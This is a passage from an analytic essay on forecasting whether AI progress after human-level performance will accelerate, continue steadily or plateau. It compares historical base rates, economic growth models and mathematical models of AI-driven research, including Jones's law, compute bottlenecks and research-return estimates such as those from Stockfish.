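Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. That points to 2024 rather than 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability, testing how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. On three of the four, progress sped up when developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, and the new trend was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Alexander's rule, applied to the measures he cares about, therefore gives a figure closer to 50 per cent than to 22.

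Lindy's Law also has incompatible versions. Alexander writes that a trend lasts as long again "on average", but his 22 per cent chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years requires the median remaining life to equal the trend's age. Ord shows that the mean is then infinite. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot stated the law with the mean remaining life equal to the age, which makes the chance 1 − (7/9)², or 40 per cent.

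The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the derivation itself. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he grants that half of all things in progress, dogs included, are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching twenty-four. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that each of the six oldest would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Once a forecaster knows how old something is, Caves argues, the forecast depends entirely on what they already believed about how long such things last. Gott's rule is the best available bet only for someone who can't identify any relevant timescale.

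For AI, several timescales are known. Developers know roughly how long it takes to build a data centre and how many more years they can keep increasing their spending at the present rate. Alexander acknowledges this and recommends the rule only to readers who distrust forecasts based on such details. The rule is another use of the principle of indifference, since Gott's version starts by giving every order of magnitude of lifespan the same weight.

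Even where the rule applies, it doesn't show whether takeoff or plateau is more likely. It gives the chance that a trend will change, whether by speeding up or slowing down, but no way to divide the 22 per cent between the two. The rule does support steady growth. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030, when Alexander's trend would be eleven years old. The chance that the trend then continues unchanged for five more years is 11/16, or 69 per cent. That leaves at most 31 per cent for takeoff and plateau together, or at most about 16 per cent each if they get equal weight. However, the arrival of millions of AI researchers is the sort of known event that might break a trend, and the rule doesn't account for it.

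### Forecasts of levelling off

Alexander describes three failed forecasts that a trend was about to flatten. In one, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. In another, the International Energy Agency predicted year after year in its *World Energy Outlook* that the growth of solar power would stall, but solar power kept growing at the same rate.

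The third forecast concerned AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

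A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, released two months after the fitted curve's inflection point, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve therefore implied a ceiling of roughly four and a half hours at most. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, gives that model's time horizon as 12 hours, with a wide margin of error.

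METR had already explained why such fits are fragile. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues also measured their curve's errors in units of time, so errors on the most capable models counted far more than errors on early ones. By that measure, the sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to predict one. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, still places the inflection point in the past and calls for better ways of evaluating forecasts.

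Alexander chose these three forecasts because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Epidemics do level off, and forecasters who know how an infection spreads can often say roughly when. The three cases show only that a sigmoid fitted to a curve that is still rising poorly predicts where the curve will stop. Forecasters who expect rapid progress make mistakes too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recounts publishing predictions for 2026 in mid-January and finding them "much too conservative" a month later. All these errors concern progress below human level, so they are mainly evidence that the trend will continue.

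### Technologies that levelled off

Alexander gives the aircraft speed record as an example of a trend that did stop. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and no country or company has wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for the next one.

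Ge and colleagues propose that AI works the same way. Their second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially as long as new ones keep arriving, and levels off after the last. On this account, exponential progress depends on continued breakthroughs, which nobody can guarantee. Their simpler forecast failed, but that doesn't refute this account.

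Past gaps between breakthroughs give mixed evidence on how long AI might have to wait for the next one. Alexander's follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, dates the main steps towards today's language models to the 1950s, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. The last three gaps, of seven, five and two years, make a long halt look unlikely, but the gap before them was 43 years. The list was also made in hindsight, and a writer in 2026 will remember more of the small steps from 2022 than from 1972.

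In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes a much larger reference class, the parts of the economy that grow much faster than the whole. He observes that such growth is common, and that it almost always slows down once the size of the whole economy starts to limit it. Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever either, unless AI makes the economy itself grow faster. By this standard, the base rate for levelling off is very high.

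The obvious objection to these comparisons is that takeoff depends on AI doing AI research, and neither the airspeed record nor a typical fast-growing industry had a comparable feedback loop. The comparisons are also weak evidence for a plateau in the five-year sense. They show that trends end, but such a plateau has to begin almost as soon as AI reaches human level, and the coincidence argument against that timing applies here too.

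### Economies that accelerated

People who expect acceleration usually cite economic growth over thousands of years. Hanson models world output since two million BC as a sequence of three growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time.

| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
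| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

The model gives industry a late date because it treats the last few centuries as one long transition, in the middle of which output was doubling about every 15 years. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode arrives and the pattern holds, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

That range looks precise only because it rests on few cases. The record contains two transitions between modes of human economic growth, and Hanson gets a third ratio by comparing the first humans with the growth of animal brains. An alternative version of his model, which fits the data almost as well, gives a next doubling time of 18 days to 4 years. His preferred version also did badly on timing. If the industrial mode had produced as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Hanson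 allows that growth may be near its limits, with no faster mode possible.

The speed of the transitions also matters, because takeoff requires a tenfold jump within a few years. In Hanson's alternative version, the change from farming to industry lasted from 1730 to 1903, far too long to count as a takeoff. But those 173 years were only a fifth of the time that output took to double under farming, and a fifth of today's 15-year doubling time is three years. One transition is very little to base a ratio on, but a forecaster could use this one to predict a change lasting a century or a few years, depending on whether they scale its length to the economy's doubling time.

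Other researchers see continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people have more ideas, that everyone can use those ideas, and that the better technology then feeds more people, so growth speeds up as the population rises. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a statistical model based on this principle to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found that the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, and the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite time, so output in the model goes to infinity, with 2047 as the median year. In the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

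Such a tiny probability applies only if the model is right. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used the same kind of equation in the 1960 population forecast that Thorstad cites. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but by 2020 the real population was growing by only about 1 per cent a year. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and may either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

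The main objection is that output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which neither Kremer's mechanism nor Roodman's curve would predict. The usual explanation is that people began having fewer children as countries became richer, so extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should extrapolate from the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

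The ancient data are also very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel asks how much of the apparent acceleration before modern times is real. Historians' population figures for those periods are partly guesses based on theories of how populations grow. If the estimate for the year 1 is too low by a factor of 1.5, the speed-up between early farming and the late Middle Ages may disappear. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than an informal argument.

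These objections weaken the case for using past growth as a base rate more than they weaken the mechanism behind it. If growth did accelerate while greater wealth led to more inventors, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did, AI could restart the acceleration, because a company with more money can run more AI researchers. That gives some support to takeoff, but only weak support to a *rapid* takeoff, since the old feedback loop took millennia to make much difference and economic output is at best a rough stand-in for AI capability.

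### Combining the reference classes

A forecaster who sees some merit in each of these histories needs a way to combine them. Davidson (2021) developed one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for a different question, the chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He started from Laplace's rule of succession and counted each year since 1956 as a failed attempt. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance over the next 16 years.

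Laplace's rule also implies that the founders of the field had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaced that figure with one based on reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He chose a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. If it is 1/300, the chance of success in the next year after 64 years without success is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4 per cent.

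The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the central estimate rises to 8 per cent, because the workforce was growing fast. If it is an increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems, the estimate is 15 per cent. Davidson gave each of these three rules a starting weight of 30 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of any rule under which the long failure to build AGI was unlikely. The weighted average was 8 per cent, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

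The part of this method that counts past failures can't be applied to takeoff and plateau, because there hasn't yet been a year of research after AI reached human level. The result therefore depends entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson found to be both the most important input and the hardest to estimate.

His point about attempts does apply to AI, and it makes a plateau look less likely. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, five calendar years without progress would include 100 million years of research work, probably far more than people have put into AI since 1956.

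The weighting transfers too. Suppose a forecaster uses just two reference classes and judges that they support the following hypothetical probabilities for the five outcomes defined earlier.

| Outcome | If AI resembles technologies that levelled off | If AI resembles the long-run economy |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 2% | 30% |
| Limited speed-up | 8% | 30% |
| Steady growth | 40% | 35% |
| Slowdown | 35% | 4% |
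| Plateau | 15% | 1% |

Giving each of the two reference classes half the weight makes takeoff about twice as likely as plateau, at 16 per cent against 8. The two outcomes are equally likely, at about 11 per cent each, only if the long-run economy gets 31 per cent of the weight.

Modest evidence would upset that balance. Suppose the forecaster thinks the acceleration of 2024 was three times as likely if AI resembles the long-run economy as it was if AI resembles technologies that levelled off. The weight on the long-run economy then rises from 31 to 57 per cent, the probability of takeoff rises to 18 per cent, and the probability of a plateau falls to 7 per cent. A forecaster who sees the acceleration as a brief spurt typical of a new S-curve would use a ratio of 1 and keep the even split.

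## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Economists and computer scientists have tried to describe AI's feedback loop with equations for how research effort improves AI and how better AI adds to research effort. Most recent models start from a law for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The threshold for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Jones's law in this form:

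growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

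Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount it does depends on its computing power, C, and on how much work it gets out of each unit of that power, which is A. So E = C × A, and Jones's law becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With computing power fixed, only efficiency (A) changes. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if r = λ/β, the returns to research, is above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate for a long time, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

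Here r means λ/β, the returns to research. Ord uses r for a different number, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which appears when Jones's law describes the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. Both numbers cross 1 when λ equals β.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the tenth takes seven weeks and all ten take about 4.5 years. If each takes 1.25 times as long, the tenth takes seven and a half years and all ten take about 33. With λ at 1, the first case corresponds to an r of about 1.47 and the second to about 0.76. (A lower λ makes the pace change more gradually for the same r, so the examples below keep λ at 1.)

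In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only five years in total, so efficiency would become infinite at the end of year five. This is the "singularity" in Epoch AI's title. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen, and treats it as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must take effect before then.

Jones's law has no ceiling, so when r is below 1, efficiency grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. In the slowing case, efficiency reaches about 1,000 times its starting level after 33 years and a million times after about 343.

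### What r implies over five years

An r above 1 is also not enough for a takeoff, which under the five-year definitions used earlier requires ten years' worth of progress within twelve months. Suppose that efficiency doubled once a year before AI reached human level, and that one doubling counts as a year's worth of progress.

| First doubling after human level | Each later doubling takes | r | Doublings in five years | Outcome |
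|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 times as long | 1.47 | No limit | Takeoff, just before the end of year five |
| 1 year | 0.9 times as long | 1.18 | 6.6 | Steady growth |
| 1 year | 1.25 times as long | 0.76 | 3.6 | Steady growth |
| 5 weeks | 1.25 times as long | 0.76 | 11.7 | Limited speed-up |
| 9 days | 1.25 times as long | 0.76 | 17.6 | Takeoff in the first year |

The last two rows are included because automation could raise the pace of progress immediately, before the feedback loop has had time to speed up or slow down. Eth and Davidson (2025) expect such a jump in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, because automated researchers would soon vastly outnumber the leading human researchers. If the jump is large enough, AI takes off even with r below 1. The takeoff in the top row instead requires room for efficiency to double nearly 17 times, a gain of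 more than 100,000-fold.

None of the rows shows a plateau, which would require less than half a doubling in five years. Lowering r doesn't produce one either. Even at an r of 0.25, where each doubling takes eight times as long as the last, there are 1.7 doublings in five years, which counts as a slowdown. A modeller can get a plateau only by adding something that Jones's law leaves out.

### Is steady growth a knife-edge?

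Epoch AI uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for accelerating and decelerating progress, and sets aside the case in which r is exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues call that case a "knife-edge" because the slightest change in r would make growth accelerate or decelerate. An advocate of equal weight might argue that if steady growth has almost no chance of happening, only two outcomes remain.

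This would confuse growth that stays exponential forever with growth that stays near its old pace for five years. If the first doubling takes a year, any r between about 0.48 and 1.36 gives steady growth over five years, and plausible values of r fall within this wide range. A fizzle is also different from a plateau.

Ord makes a different reply, about long-run growth. An r of exactly 1 looks improbable if we assume that progress depends on some power of A and then pick the power at random, but Ord argues that this result comes mostly from the assumed functional form. Suppose instead that A is the number of AI researchers and that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. A then grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, and the number of doublings grows exponentially. An AI that had gained 10 doublings by one date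 and 20 a year later would have gained 40 a year after that. A grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date.

Ord concedes that this middle zone is narrow in a continuous model, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it. The reply still shows that a probability of zero can mean little, because spreading credence smoothly over r gives every exact value a probability of zero, including the correct one. Someone who considered other formulas would also spread their credence differently.

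### How long each trip round the loop takes

Jones's law treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and considers it a neglected part of the problem.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose AI could do all the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This explosion happens because each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If every round took two years, AI would complete only two rounds in four years, and its capability would still be finite, however much each round added.

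Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time, a singularity, if and only if the total time for all the trips is finite and their gains add up without limit. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* of a year, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each trip multiplies capability enormously. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, the total is about 101 years, and there is a singularity even if the *n*th trip adds only 1/*n* to capability.

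Those two cases look almost identical for the first five years, with AI completing the loop roughly 80 times in one and 90 times in the other. Takeoff depends on what happens in those years, so whether capability would ever become infinite matters very little to it.

A minimum generation time matters much more. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months. Suppose again that each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, but that each trip round the loop brings one doubling and takes at least three months. Efficiency still doubles seven times in the first four years or so. It then settles at four doublings a year, for a total of about 11 in five years, which is a limited speed-up rather than a takeoff. But if developers could get three doublings out of each trip, the same three-month minimum would allow twelve doublings a year.

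Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could overcome this obstacle by continuing to shorten training runs. Ord expects some minimum time to remain, but says it varies widely with the kind of improvement. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

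Ord combines these limits into a possible history of an intelligence explosion. AI first improves exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards what machines need, and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and levels off. If AI reaches human level near the start of this history, a takeoff could follow within a few years, and the plateau would come later.

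Ord writes that the ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data, or from limits on what any intelligence could do with the energy of one star. Improvement might also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Only a ceiling very close to human level would produce a plateau within five years. Ord also explains that Jones's law never produces a plateau because its diminishing returns follow the same pattern at every scale, which is a convenient feature of the formula and not a discovery about AI.

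Ord proves that measuring returns over a finite stretch of progress can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we assume a formula for the rest. Suppose AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This could be the start of a singularity, but if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. Takeoff requires r to stay high only for a finite number of doublings. Measurements covering those doublings would settle whether it happens, but the ones we have come from levels of efficiency that AI has already passed.

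### Delays and a limited runway

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also derives a threshold of 1, but in a different way. Its model divides how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity by how much harder it makes the next improvement. This ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effects die away.

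Delay limits the rate of amplification. Even with more staff or computing power, the rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement can double no faster than about once every ten months.

Burtsev also assumes a limit that AI research can approach but not pass without a new paradigm. Let the distance from today's AI to that limit be 1, and let *x* be the distance covered so far. In the version Burtsev uses for illustration, difficulty rises as 2/(1 − *x*). If each improvement raises later productivity by a constant factor that gives a reproduction number of 2 today, the number falls to 1 at the halfway point and to 0 at the limit. Burtsev's illustrative scenarios happen to place human level at the halfway point, so in this example the loop would amplify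 improvements until AI reaches human level and damp them afterwards.

This is one of the few models in which takeoff and plateau are both possible, and which one occurs depends on where human level lies on the runway. Burtsev's figures are not estimates of that location. In this model, the pace of progress can also be a misleading guide to the outcome. A developer that doubles its computing power may speed up research without changing the reproduction number, and a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time.

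### When labour runs short of computing power

In Jones's law with AI researchers, computing power matters only because it runs them. But researchers also use computing power for experiments, and a larger AI workforce may not be much use without more of it. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means that if researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by 2 per cent.

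*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) builds this into a model of AI research. The table shows the results of its formula if labour increases a million-fold while computing power for experiments stays fixed. The two start in equal amounts and are given equal importance.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort compared with before | What an explosion requires |
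|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Ideas that get easier to find |
| 1 | 1,000 times | r above 2 |
| 2 | About 250,000 times | r above 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never more than double, because the extra researchers soon run out of computing power to test their ideas. An explosion would then need a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to cause an explosion by themselves. The original threshold applies again at any elasticity above 1, because labour can substitute for computing power in the long run.

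Both sides of this dispute have a reasonable account of how research works. More labour might replace experiments if AI researchers choose them better, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at close to full size.

Much depends on what counts as an experiment. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips may support a growing number of them. Whitfill and Wu consider a version that counts only experiments near the size of the largest current models. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they improve the experiments and the largest models in equal proportion. Whitfill and Wu also got opposite estimates of whether labour can replace computing power, depending on which version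 they used.

A compute bottleneck this severe would probably prevent a takeoff, but it would not by itself cause a plateau. Suppose β is 1, research effort doubles once and then stays constant, and the first doubling of efficiency would have taken a year without the extra effort. With it, the first doubling takes six months, the second a year and the third two years. Efficiency grows steadily, doubling about three and a half times in five years, even if developers buy no new chips.

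### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions another feature of Jones's law, which is that enough researchers can achieve any rate of progress, even if they duplicate some of each other's work. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

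AI research has sequences of this kind too. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need ways to share results and avoid duplicating work. The number of researchers a project can use at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, an r above 1 produces the usual explosion. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once. Over five years, that rise would be a takeoff if it were at least tenfold, and a limited speed-up if it were smaller.

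In Trammell's model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees a lasting acceleration, though an r below 1 still rules one out. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but hardly anyone has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. AI systems doing research can also start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people.

### Cheaper workers and better workers

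If doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, then enough poor researchers can do anything a brilliant one can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

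Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of some can't fully make up for doing too little of others. A software explosion can last only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

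Efficiency alone runs into the bottleneck Thorstad describes, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, the maximum gain is again tenfold if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Either gain is large enough for a takeoff in principle, but progress can't keep accelerating unless the share of tasks done by people continues to shrink.

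Making AI more capable is not enough to sustain the pace of progress if computing power stays fixed. When AI learns to do more tasks, it has to spread the same computing power across all of them. People can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which helps for a while, but the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. If each idea is harder to find than the last, a fixed workforce eventually makes slower progress, even if it can do every task.

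In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate while the human share of research keeps shrinking without reaching zero. This makes the model easier to compare with today's partly automated research. However, the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so satisfying both conditions would not remove the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe.

### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, but it can barely improve further until somebody improves the other process.

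Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest spurts where checking results takes few resources, as when AI makes a model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in the design of new architectures.

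A doubling that took a month instead of a year would look like takeoff at the time. A forecaster who extrapolated from it would predict twelve doublings in the next year, but the process AI had improved might yield no further gains. Several spurts in a row could still add up to a takeoff, so the possibility that a spurt will end is more a reason to distrust short records of fast progress than to expect a plateau.

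Progress may also accelerate only in certain abilities. The loop needs AI to get better at finding algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues count as a narrow capability. The broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy may depend on data that AI can't produce by improving algorithms. Ord similarly worries that even unlimited computing power might not raise performance much on tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

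In such a world, AI could advance rapidly in coding and mathematics while barely improving at running a business or judging which research is worth doing. Measures of software efficiency would then show a takeoff, while measures of broad capabilities might show a plateau. The two hypotheses exclude one another only if both refer to the same measure of capability. A takeoff in narrow capabilities and a plateau in broad ones could happen in the same year, so putting equal weight on them would not divide up the possibilities.

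### Loops outside the software

Most of these models hold computing power fixed to isolate the software loop, but better AI earns money that buys more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback together: a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps another, and an economic loop, in which higher output leads to more spending on research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

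A software loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can therefore be part of a larger process that does. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the channels add up. If software contributed 0.8 and spending on chips and data contributed 0.3, the total of 1.1 would be enough for acceleration. In one of their loops, more capable AI raises revenue, which pays for the computing power to train the next system, with no need for better algorithms.

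In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Even a strong loop might therefore take longer than the five years the hypotheses cover if it needs new factories.

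Companies also learn from one another. Burtsev shows that an industry can amplify improvements even if no single company could. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements at the other add 0.5. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration.

All of these wider loops make takeoff or a limited speed-up somewhat more likely, and a plateau less likely.

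### From a model to a prior

The models differ less about takeoff, which is possible in all of them, than about whether AI can plateau soon after reaching human level.

| Model | What takeoff requires | Can AI plateau within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's law with AI labour, as in Epoch AI | r well above 1, or a large jump in pace at the start | No |
| Whitfill and Wu | The same, without a severe shortage of computing power for experiments | No |
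| Trammell | The same, with enough ways to divide up the work | No |
| Tadepalli | Enough AI labour, on a large enough share of the tasks | No |
| Davidson and colleagues | Loops strong and fast enough across research and the economy | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Loops that stay strong as bottlenecks appear | Yes, if capabilities hit a hard ceiling |
| Ord | A short generation time and plenty of room to improve | Yes, if the ceiling is just above human level |
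| Burtsev | A reproduction number above 1 and plenty of runway | Yes, if the runway ends just above human level |

The models in the five rows marked "No" use an existing formula in which progress never stops. Researchers chose it to study acceleration, and they could add a ceiling with one extra term, so these rows should not count as evidence against a plateau.

Agreeing on a model also does not settle how probable takeoff is. The table shows the chance of takeoff within five years under the simplest model, Jones's law with AI labour, for three ways of spreading credence over the same range of r as before, 1/4 to 4.

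| Spread credence evenly over | Takeoff, if the pace starts unchanged | Takeoff, if the pace starts ten times faster | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 68% | 80% | 0% |
| log r | 36% | 50% | 0% |
| 1/r | 12% | 20% | 0% |

Three people could accept every equation in the model and still assign takeoff probabilities of 12, 36 and 68 per cent. They could use the model to identify the facts they disagree about, but they would need other evidence to settle them. Simulations have the same limitation. Both of Tadepalli's conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The figure therefore does not by itself support an even split.

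The models make equal weight easier to examine. Suppose an advocate accepts Jones's law, spreads credence evenly over log r and expects the pace to start unchanged. To make takeoff and plateau equally likely, they need to add a 27 per cent chance that some ceiling stops AI within half a year's worth of progress beyond human level. Takeoff and plateau would then each get 27 per cent, leaving 46 per cent for the outcomes in between. If automation made the pace ten times faster at once, the chance of such a ceiling would have to be 33 per cent. The advocate has to justify the chance they assign to a ceiling without appealing to the growing difficulty of finding ideas, because r already takes that into account.

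## Estimates of research returns from historical data

Economists first measured r for technologies other than AI. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If software efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every eighteen months, efficiency doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5. This method works only if both growth rates have been steady for a long time.

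Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues used this ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which covers crops, medicines, computer chips and the whole US economy. They found an r of about 0.32 for the economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so an r of 0.32 implies productivity growth of about 1.4 per cent a year.

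With an r that low, a software takeoff would need an enormous initial speed-up. If AI did all the research on fixed computing power and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before. But the whole economy is only loosely comparable to AI software. Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom's group measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, whereas the software loop adds only labour.

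### Chess engines and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, looked for evidence closer to AI. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes, so the number of tests is a record of effort, and they also estimate each new version's gain in playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings in computing time and estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Assuming normally distributed errors and no other evidence, this implies about a 13 per cent chance that r exceeds 1 for chess engines.

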